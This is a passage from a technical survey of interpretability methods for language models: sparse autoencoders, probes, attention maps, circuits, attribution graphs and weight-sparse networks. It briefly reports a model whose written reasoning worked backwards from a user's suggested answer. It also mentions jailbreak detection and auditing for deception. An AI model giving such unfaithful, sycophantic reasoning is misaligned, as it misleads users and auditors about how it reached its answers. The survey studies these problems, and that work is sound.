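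A viewer may also see the words that a feature promotes. The software finds them by multiplying the feature's column of W_d by the model's unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) shows the result for a feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. The top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest", so one can guess the feature's subject without reading any texts.

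Researchers turn a feature up by adding a multiple of its column to the residual stream, which is called steering. They switch it off by subtracting the amount it currently contributes. Liu and Deng did this to 100 features per layer that each had a coherent list of promoted words, using the text where each feature was most active. The score of the feature's top word typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. A change of 0.8 alters the word's odds relative to a word with an unchanged score by a factor of about 2.2. For equally strong features without a coherent list, the typical change was at most 0.13.

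In the two Gemma models tested, only about a quarter of features had a coherent word list, though this share depends on the cut-offs chosen. The others may have effects that a word list can't show, such as changing which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to.

Dictionaries also have far too many features for a person to read. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with dictionaries for all 26 layers of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Each has about 65,000 features, for a total of 1.7 million. The researchers' tool finds features by comparing a search word with the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries. A search for "fox" brought up features about Fox News. Because the tool searches only the machine-written labels, a good feature with a bad label is hard to find.

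### Whether a feature is still part of the model

The model computes a neuron's activation and uses it in later calculations, but the autoencoder computes a feature's value. The model runs the same way whether or not anyone has trained an autoencoder. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) accordingly calls features learned approximations of a model, while neurons are part of the model itself. Researchers also choose how many features the dictionary contains and how many can be active, because the model doesn't determine either number.

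The features don't account for the whole activation, either. If a car and a ship appear together in the two-neuron example, x is (−1, 0) and the autoencoder returns f = (0, 0.5, 0.5). The rebuilt vector is (−0.5, 0), half of the original. On real activations, one of the better autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained accounted for 85% of the variance.

The part of an activation that is lost in rebuilding can contain important information. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, trained a probe to detect harmful requests. When they gave it rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Researchers who steer a model can avoid this loss by changing only the chosen feature and leaving the unexplained remainder in place. The model then works normally, but nobody knows what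 the remainder contributes.

A dictionary is best seen as a post-hoc description of a model's internals. It starts from the model's real activations, and people can test it by changing those activations, but a second network learns the features used to describe them.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If every dictionary contained the same features, it wouldn't matter much that a second network had found them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the random numbers from which training started. They then matched each feature with a counterpart in the other dictionary and counted the two as shared if their directions were similar enough. (The cosine similarity had to be at least 0.7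 for both the encoder and the decoder, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.)

Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared, and only 30% were shared for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the others.

Many, but not all, of the unshared features are hard to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its behaviour well. The closest match in the second autoencoder's dictionary responded to characters embedded in longer words, so someone who trained only that autoencoder would not have known about the country-name feature.

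The older kind of autoencoder, which uses ReLU and penalizes the sum of entries, gives more consistent results. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared between runs, although they used smaller dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that a dictionary can work well even if its features aren't reproducible.

The features learned also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some made the rebuilt activations more accurate because they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made them less accurate because they duplicated what the smaller dictionary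 already contained.

A larger dictionary can merge features that a smaller one keeps separate, rather than only adding missing ones, because training rewards having few features active at once. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have a single feature for each combination, even though the model may represent colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. When they trained another autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary, it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that choosing a dictionary size is subjective and recommend trying several.

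An auditor who finds no features about deception in a dictionary can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception. The concept might appear in a larger dictionary, in one from another training run, or in the part of the activation that the autoencoder left out.

### Comparison with random baselines

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect measures, such as how accurately a feature's label predicts when it will fire. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these measures could distinguish a properly trained autoencoder from one whose learning was restricted. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder instead. In a third, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting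 point.

The baselines scored close to the trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against the autoencoders' 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single feature. At editing a single fact, for instance moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

The third baseline came closest overall, but it is less random than it sounds. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so a direction that can move to a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point has a lot of freedom to learn. The stricter baselines did clearly worse on some tests. For example, fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. The result still shows that a good score is weak evidence that training found the right directions.

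Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the researcher knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

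Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the activations. Labels for the resulting features often scored about as well as labels for features of the trained models, especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

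The random networks may have scored highly because their activations still depend on the input word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "the" or "watermelon" even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activated each feature. In random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained models they responded to more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The autoencoders had therefore picked up something the model learned, but the usual scores didn't measure it.

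Other measures have problems too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, and recommends dropping two of its measures. At some settings, an autoencoder's scores on both got worse the longer it trained. Chanin also trained four similar designs from three random starting points each. On several measures, the best-scoring design was different for each starting point. Researchers who run such a test once to choose between two designs may just be picking the one with the luckier starting point. For image models, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of interpretability didn't correlate with one another.

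### Features that fail to fire

The top texts for a feature show when it fires, but not when it should have fired and didn't. A feature whose top texts are all harmful requests might miss most other harmful requests. Tian and colleagues tested this by giving a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asking for 10 more like them. For a feature that fires on "watermelon" in a news item about expensive Densuke watermelons, the new texts included a recipe for sorbet. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires. They left out the feature's written label, because otherwise a low score might only mean that the label was wrong.

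One study tested a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts meant to activate them, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Human judges confirmed that the texts did not cause these failures. They couldn't tell 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

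Those 82 features are only 6% of the total, so most features passed. But the test excluded 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries because they fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened texts, and those may well be less reliable. Average sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Choosing the older ReLU autoencoders, the most consistent kind, doesn't solve the problem, because they were among the least sensitive.

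Feature absorption is one known reason that a feature's top texts can mislead. If a dictionary has features for both mathematics and algebra, the sparsity penalty is lower when only the algebra feature is used for a text on algebra. The mathematics feature then fires on mathematical texts except those about algebra, and its top texts don't show the exception.

### Comparison with simple probes

For many practical purposes, the alternative to a dictionary is a linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two on 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as incorrect labels. Classifiers that used the dictionary's features did better than probes on some datasets but worse on average. Adding these classifiers to a set of simpler methods didn't consistently improve results.

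In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, reported similar results. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised by jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for the final test, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful features to handle this change in prompts better, because it would be less likely to pick up irrelevant details.

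Instead, a linear probe reached an AUC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, and the best single features did worse, even after the team trained the autoencoders further on chats. Combinations of five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing this result and other groups' disappointing attempts to use them for steering and for removing knowledge from models.

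The probe's score of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement, so this task could expose a weakness in the dictionary but could hardly show an advantage. The probe had also benefited from the autoencoder, which helped the team find a flaw in the dataset. One of the features that separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this and similar flaws before the comparison.

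### The defenders' reply

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind experiment really tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts. Even a dictionary that split every activation perfectly into human concepts, he argued, might not make a better classifier. He thought much of the result counts against interpretability in general. The DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it still counts against autoencoders if probes can do it and autoencoders can't.

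Marks would prefer tests in which a person uses the meaning of the features. For example, if all the doctors in the training data for a classifier of professions are men, someone can look through the features the classifier uses and remove those about gender, without needing examples that separate gender from profession. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which makes the method's success less impressive, but argues that the method could still help where no such shortcut exists.

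The most widely supported defence of dictionaries is that they are useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know the concept, while an autoencoder needs no labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues made this argument in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The DeepMind team largely agreed, and its question-mark feature is a good example. One member of the team compared autoencoders to clustering, which sorts data into useful groups without any claim that they are the true ones, and Marks accepted the comparison.

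*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods could also uncover flaws in datasets, for example by looking at the texts that a probe scores highest. Marks reports that when teams searched for a model's hidden objective in an exercise, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using dictionaries.

Some of the disappointing results with steering may come from choosing the wrong features. Researchers often pick features that fire on relevant texts, but Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this is a poor way to predict the effect of changing them. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a statistical test ranked first hardly changed this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised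 it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards to illustrate the problem, but they found the same problem with four combinations of model and dictionary.

An alternative method uses the model's weights to calculate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. When switching off a feature had any effect, this method correctly predicted 91–97% of the time whether the answer would become more or less likely. Predictions based on how the feature and the answer vary together were right only 17–35% of the time. Features selected by the weight-based method also had larger effects on prompts not used in the selection.

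## Attention maps, circuits and the weights themselves

Researchers look at the connections in a model to see how its active neurons or features act on one another, which even a complete list of them would not show. The easiest connections to display are the links between text positions, which attention heads compute separately for each text.

### What an attention map shows

An attention map is a table of one head's attention shares for one text, with one row for each position that receives information and one column for each position that supplies it. For example, if the head's scores for two positions are 3 and 1, the map shows 0.88 and 0.12. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) shows the two usual ways to draw an attention map, as a heatmap or as two copies of the text with lines between them.

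Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so a text of 100 tokens gives 1,024 maps with 5,050 shares each. Some maps are easy to recognise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) mentions heads that detect acronyms and heads that seem to link a pronoun to the word it stands for.

A map shows where a head gets information, but not what the information is. How much a position contributes depends on its value vector as well as its share. Suppose the values are single numbers. One word has a share of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and another has a share of 0.1 and a value of 5. They contribute 0.09 and 0.5, so the word that stands out on the map supplies less than a sixth of the total.

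The column labels on an attention map can also mislead. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives the example of a question-answering model that puts the most attention on "garden" in "John travelled to the garden". This doesn't necessarily mean the word itself mattered, because in a model with many layers, attention heads operate on vectors rather than the text, and the vector at "garden" may already contain information from "John" and "travelled".

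### The dispute over attention as explanation

In the late 2010s, many text classifiers were recurrent networks, which read words one after another, with an added attention step that gave each word a share of the total weight. Researchers often presented these shares as the importance of each word. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this by comparing the shares with measures of how sensitive the output is to each word, and often found no correlation. They also found very different sets of shares that left the prediction the same. If the model makes the same prediction whether attention falls mostly on "terrible" or on "the", it's hard to call either set of shares the reason for the prediction.

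The second result can occur when two positions have nearly the same value vector, because a head can then move its attention from one to the other with little change in its output. Value vectors can easily be this similar in a recurrent network, since the vector at each word also carries information about the words around it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. They proposed four tests:

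- Give every word an equal share. If the classifier does just as well, the task doesn't need attention and can't settle the question.
- Retrain the model from different random numbers to see how much the shares vary anyway.
- Fix the shares in place and use them in a simpler model, to see whether they help it.
- Train a whole network to make the same predictions with different shares, instead of changing the shares of a finished one.

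Researchers could train networks whose attention shares were very different from those learned in ordinary training, but these substitute shares did badly in a simpler model. So the ordinary shares contain information about the task that the substitutes lack. This counters the claim that attention is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the word with the largest share is the reason for a particular prediction.

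*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned using attention to find the most important input words when other methods, such as integrated gradients, were designed to do that. In 2023, *Explainability for Large Language Models* still described the debate as unlikely to end soon. The two sides' results are compatible, though, and together they support a modest use of attention maps. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) suggests using them to spot a model that attends to the wrong part of its input, when someone knows which part is right.

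### Finding and checking a circuit

Researchers who study mechanisms treat an attention map as one step in a longer calculation. They ask why the head attended where it did, which depends on its query and key weights, and what it copied from there, which depends on its value weights.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". In a small two-layer model, two attention heads work together to predict this token. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" records that the previous token was "Aunt". The second, called an induction head, attends from the last "Aunt" to a position that follows an earlier "Aunt" and raises the score of the token there. The second head's attention map shows a strong link to "Sally",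 but that link depends on the information the first head copied.

These two heads form a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one identifiable task. The usual way to establish a circuit has three steps:

1. Propose the parts, either from a guess about the mechanism or by estimating every part's influence on the output.
2. Switch parts off, or swap their activations for ones from another input.
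3. Measure how the output changes, and revise the proposal if it doesn't change as expected.

To swap activations, a researcher might run a model on "The parents", where it prefers "are" as the next word, and on "The parent", where it prefers "is". The researcher then copies one activation from the second run into the first. If the preference shifts towards "is", that activation carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural.

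Arora and colleagues, who found that about 200 neurons nearly suffice for this choice, score a circuit with two numbers. Let m be the model's preference for "are", measured as the score of "are" minus the score of "is". Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit on − m with everything off) / (m of the full model − m with everything off)

"Off" here means fixed at the average activation. The second number, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit off and the rest of the model on. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything off, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for the rest alone. Then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

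Both numbers are necessary because a model may have two circuits that can each do the whole job. Each then has a faithfulness of 1, but switching off only one of them changes nothing. Arora and colleagues also checked their circuits on sentence pairs they had not used to select the neurons. These included sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", in which the noun closest to the verb isn't its subject.

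The result can depend on whether turning a neuron "off" means setting it to zero or to its average activation. In the two-neuron network that computes the distance between x1 and x2, the second neuron's activation is already 0 for the input (3, 1), so setting it to zero leaves the output at 2. If its average activation over many inputs is 1, setting it to that average raises the output to 3, and the neuron appears to matter even though it contributed nothing. Using the average here also makes both neurons active at once, which no real input does.

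Such experiments don't rule out false discoveries either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic automated much of the first step. For a single prompt, their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features led to the next token and how they affected one another.

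The features come from a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has only a few features active at a time, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing an activation. It can therefore replace the MLP. In the cross-layer version that Anthropic uses, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

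Replacing every MLP in this way gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part of each MLP output as an "error node" and fix all attention shares at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

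With the attention fixed, the direct effects between features just add up. The strength of an edge is

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

where the weight measures how strongly the direction that s writes drives the direction that t detects. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 into a feature that promotes "Austin", the edge is 1.5. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold.

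The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Software removes the nodes and edges that matter least, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it works out the state first or has memorised the answer.

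In the simplified graph, each node is a group of features. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group called "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed a group called "say Austin", which raises the score of the token "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

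The labels are rough. For example, one of the "Texas" features responds to text about Texas law and government, which has little to do with this question.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a stronger change than switching it off. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model output something other than a capital.

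The most convincing result came from swapping one state's features for another's. The researchers found the "California" features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, there would be no reason to expect that answer.

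Another graph helps check whether a model's written reasoning is true. Claude was asked to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The graph showed Claude working backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and presenting that as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning changed to match. They chose this example because they already suspected this behaviour, and an auditor without that suspicion would find it harder to detect.

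### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Fixing the attention shares removes part of the explanation. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not why the head attended to that position. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and omits the step that identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added this step by explaining attention in terms of pairs of features, one at each of the two positions the head connects.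 *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) calls this progress but says the resulting attention circuits are usually not simple, because the computation is spread over many heads.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so nothing can be traced back past them. In one case, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, which often involves unusual prompts.

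The graphs also omit inactive features by default. Claude has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Claude makes up an answer about someone it doesn't know, the reason may be that a "can't answer" feature failed to fire, which a diagram of active features can't show.

Finally, the replacement can reach the same output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the replacement and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. Cross-layer features contribute to the problem by merging steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them all into the first layer,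 which makes the graph easier to read but changes the order of the steps.

Using the model's own neurons avoids the replacement. Arora and colleagues traced a similar question about cities, states and capitals through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Small sets of neurons handled single steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoder features on all their measures, but had selected neurons only by how strongly they fired. Arora and colleagues selected them by estimated effect on the output, using a better estimate than most earlier circuit studies had.

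Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone make attribution graphs for some open-weight models. However, Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models fully into mechanisms. It now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

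### Reading weights without data

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. The weights determine what a model does with every prompt, so an explanation read directly from them could cover cases that nobody has tried.

The best-known success is a very small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113 and analysed in 2023. Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The researchers looked for repeating waves in the table of weights that turns each number into a vector, and found that it used only a few frequencies. In effect, the network places each number at an angle on several circles. It then adds the angles using the identity

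cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A wave with one turn every 12 hours gives this correct answer a score of 1, but it also gives the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, scores of 0.87. Adding a second wave with five turns every 12 hours raises the correct answer's score to 2, while no other answer scores more than 1. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by studying activations and removing frequencies. They had the advantage of knowing the exact task, which has only 12,769 possible inputs.

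Language models have no such short list of inputs, but researchers can still read some of their connections from the weights. Liu and Deng, who identified the words that a dictionary feature promotes, used the same kind of multiplication to find the tokens that activate it. They also multiplied each feature's direction by the query and key weights of the next layer. This shows whether a feature, when active at a position, changes where that position attends or how much later positions attend to it.

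In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features with a coherent list of promoted words rises from almost zero in the early layers to over half in the last. Features with a coherent list of input tokens become rarer with depth and have nearly disappeared after the first third of the model. This fits the idea that early layers detect input words and late layers determine output words. The calculation requires no text, although training the dictionary required running the model on a lot of it.

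Weights alone don't show which connections a model ever uses. When features overlap, a feature for bridges may have a sizeable weight into one for German grammar that has no effect, because the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that such interference often made the general weights between their features harder to interpret than a graph for one prompt. Ignoring connections between features that are never active together would reduce this interference, but it would also remove real connections through which one feature keeps another from firing.

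### Splitting weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights instead of its activations. It aims to write the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter for any one input.

The two-neuron network has four incoming weights, 1 and −1 for the first neuron and −1 and 1 for the second. All four belong to one simple component, which computes x1 − x2 and sends it to the first neuron unchanged and to the second with its sign flipped. If we read the weights one by one, we might miss that both neurons depend on the same difference.

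In a large network, a training procedure has to find the components. Dan Braun and colleagues published a method for this in January 2025, and a version called stochastic parameter decomposition followed that June. The components should add up to the original weights, which ties them closely to the model. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) raises a worry that people also have about sparse autoencoders, that the components may reflect the goal of the procedure instead of the model's own computation. Heimersheim co-wrote the January paper, which gives the criticism some credibility.

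### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers to be easier to read from the start. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has just a few connections.

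The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predict code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

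The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. The circuit's main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine the circuit uses.

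A second circuit led to a prediction about new inputs. When the model closes a list in Python, it needs one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the model determines which by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two such signals average 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.02 over 100. A long enough list should therefore cause the model to write one closing bracket when it needs two, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they rely on a similar method.

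The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best ones. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand also took about a day of a researcher's work.

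A sparse model might still help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues took an already trained dense model and trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest training such sparse models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, to limit the computation needed.

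In follow-up work, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether single weights in sparse models have a clear role across all texts, not just in one task. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program to pick out such places, for example words like "called" and "shouted" in stories. To test the program, they restored the weight only at the places it picked out, and then only everywhere else. The program passed if the first change repaired at least 75% of the damage, the second repaired no more than 25%, and the program picked out no more than half of all positions.

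| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the non-zero weights tested, all from MLP layers. More than a tenth of the weights in the dense models seemed to have a clear role at first, but almost none of those descriptions were still accurate on the new texts. Sparse training clearly helps, and among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed reliably. Most weights have no short description that works, though some have so little effect that there may be nothing to describe.

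## Reading labels and words from activations

Dictionaries and circuits reveal parts that someone then has to label, whereas probes and lenses start with the labels. A researcher using a probe chooses a label, such as "Spanish", and looks for it in the activations. With a lens, the possible labels are the tokens in the model's vocabulary.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish Spanish texts from Portuguese ones:

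1. The researcher collects a few thousand texts and labels the Spanish ones 1 and the Portuguese ones 0.
2. The model processes each text, and the software stores the residual stream vector h at the last token in one layer.
3. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from h, which produces one weight for each entry of h and a constant.
4. The researcher tests the regression on new texts.

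If the stream had only two entries, the probe might have weights (2, −1) and constant −1. For a new text with h = (1.5, 0.5), the log-odds are 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe gives an 82% probability that the text is Spanish.

This is the same kind of equation that predicted pneumonia deaths, but its inputs have no names, so reading the weights one at a time is of little use. Together, the weights define a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far h lies along it. Some of the weights may only cancel noise, as with the brain sensors. A simpler method avoids this by subtracting the average activation for Portuguese texts from the average for Spanish ones.

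### Information that is present but unused

If a probe labels new texts correctly, the activations must contain information that distinguishes the labels. But the probe may have learned much of the labelling itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task to check this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the researcher gives every word a random label instead, so that "cat" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. The model never learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which label. If it scores 97% on the real parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, most of its success could come from recognising words.

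Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it can change a conclusion. In ELMo, a language model from 2018, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but were much less selective.

A control task doesn't test whether the model uses the information, so researchers have to change the activations to find out. They might remove the part of h that lies along the Spanish direction and let the model continue the text. If it still writes Spanish, either it doesn't need this information to continue or it has another copy elsewhere. If the output does change, they should also try a change of the same size in a random direction, because any large enough change disrupts a model.

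### Units trained to carry named concepts

Designers can also build a model so that it has to use the labels. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts a set of named concepts and then uses only those to predict its answer. A model that identifies birds might have one unit for "hooked beak" and another for "striped wing". People have to label the training images with these concepts as well as the species, but a user who notices that the model got the beak wrong can correct that unit and see whether the predicted species changes.

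The answer has to go through the named units, but, as with the concepts in Steerling-8B, a unit may carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Hawks and owls both have hooked beaks, so the beak unit should have the same value for both. If it gives 0.90 for hawks and 0.99 for owls, the rest of the model can tell them apart by the beak unit alone. Training encourages this because it makes the species predictions more accurate and only slightly reduces accuracy on the concept. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept models encode information beyond their named concepts, and that the natural remedies don't fully prevent it.

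### The logit lens

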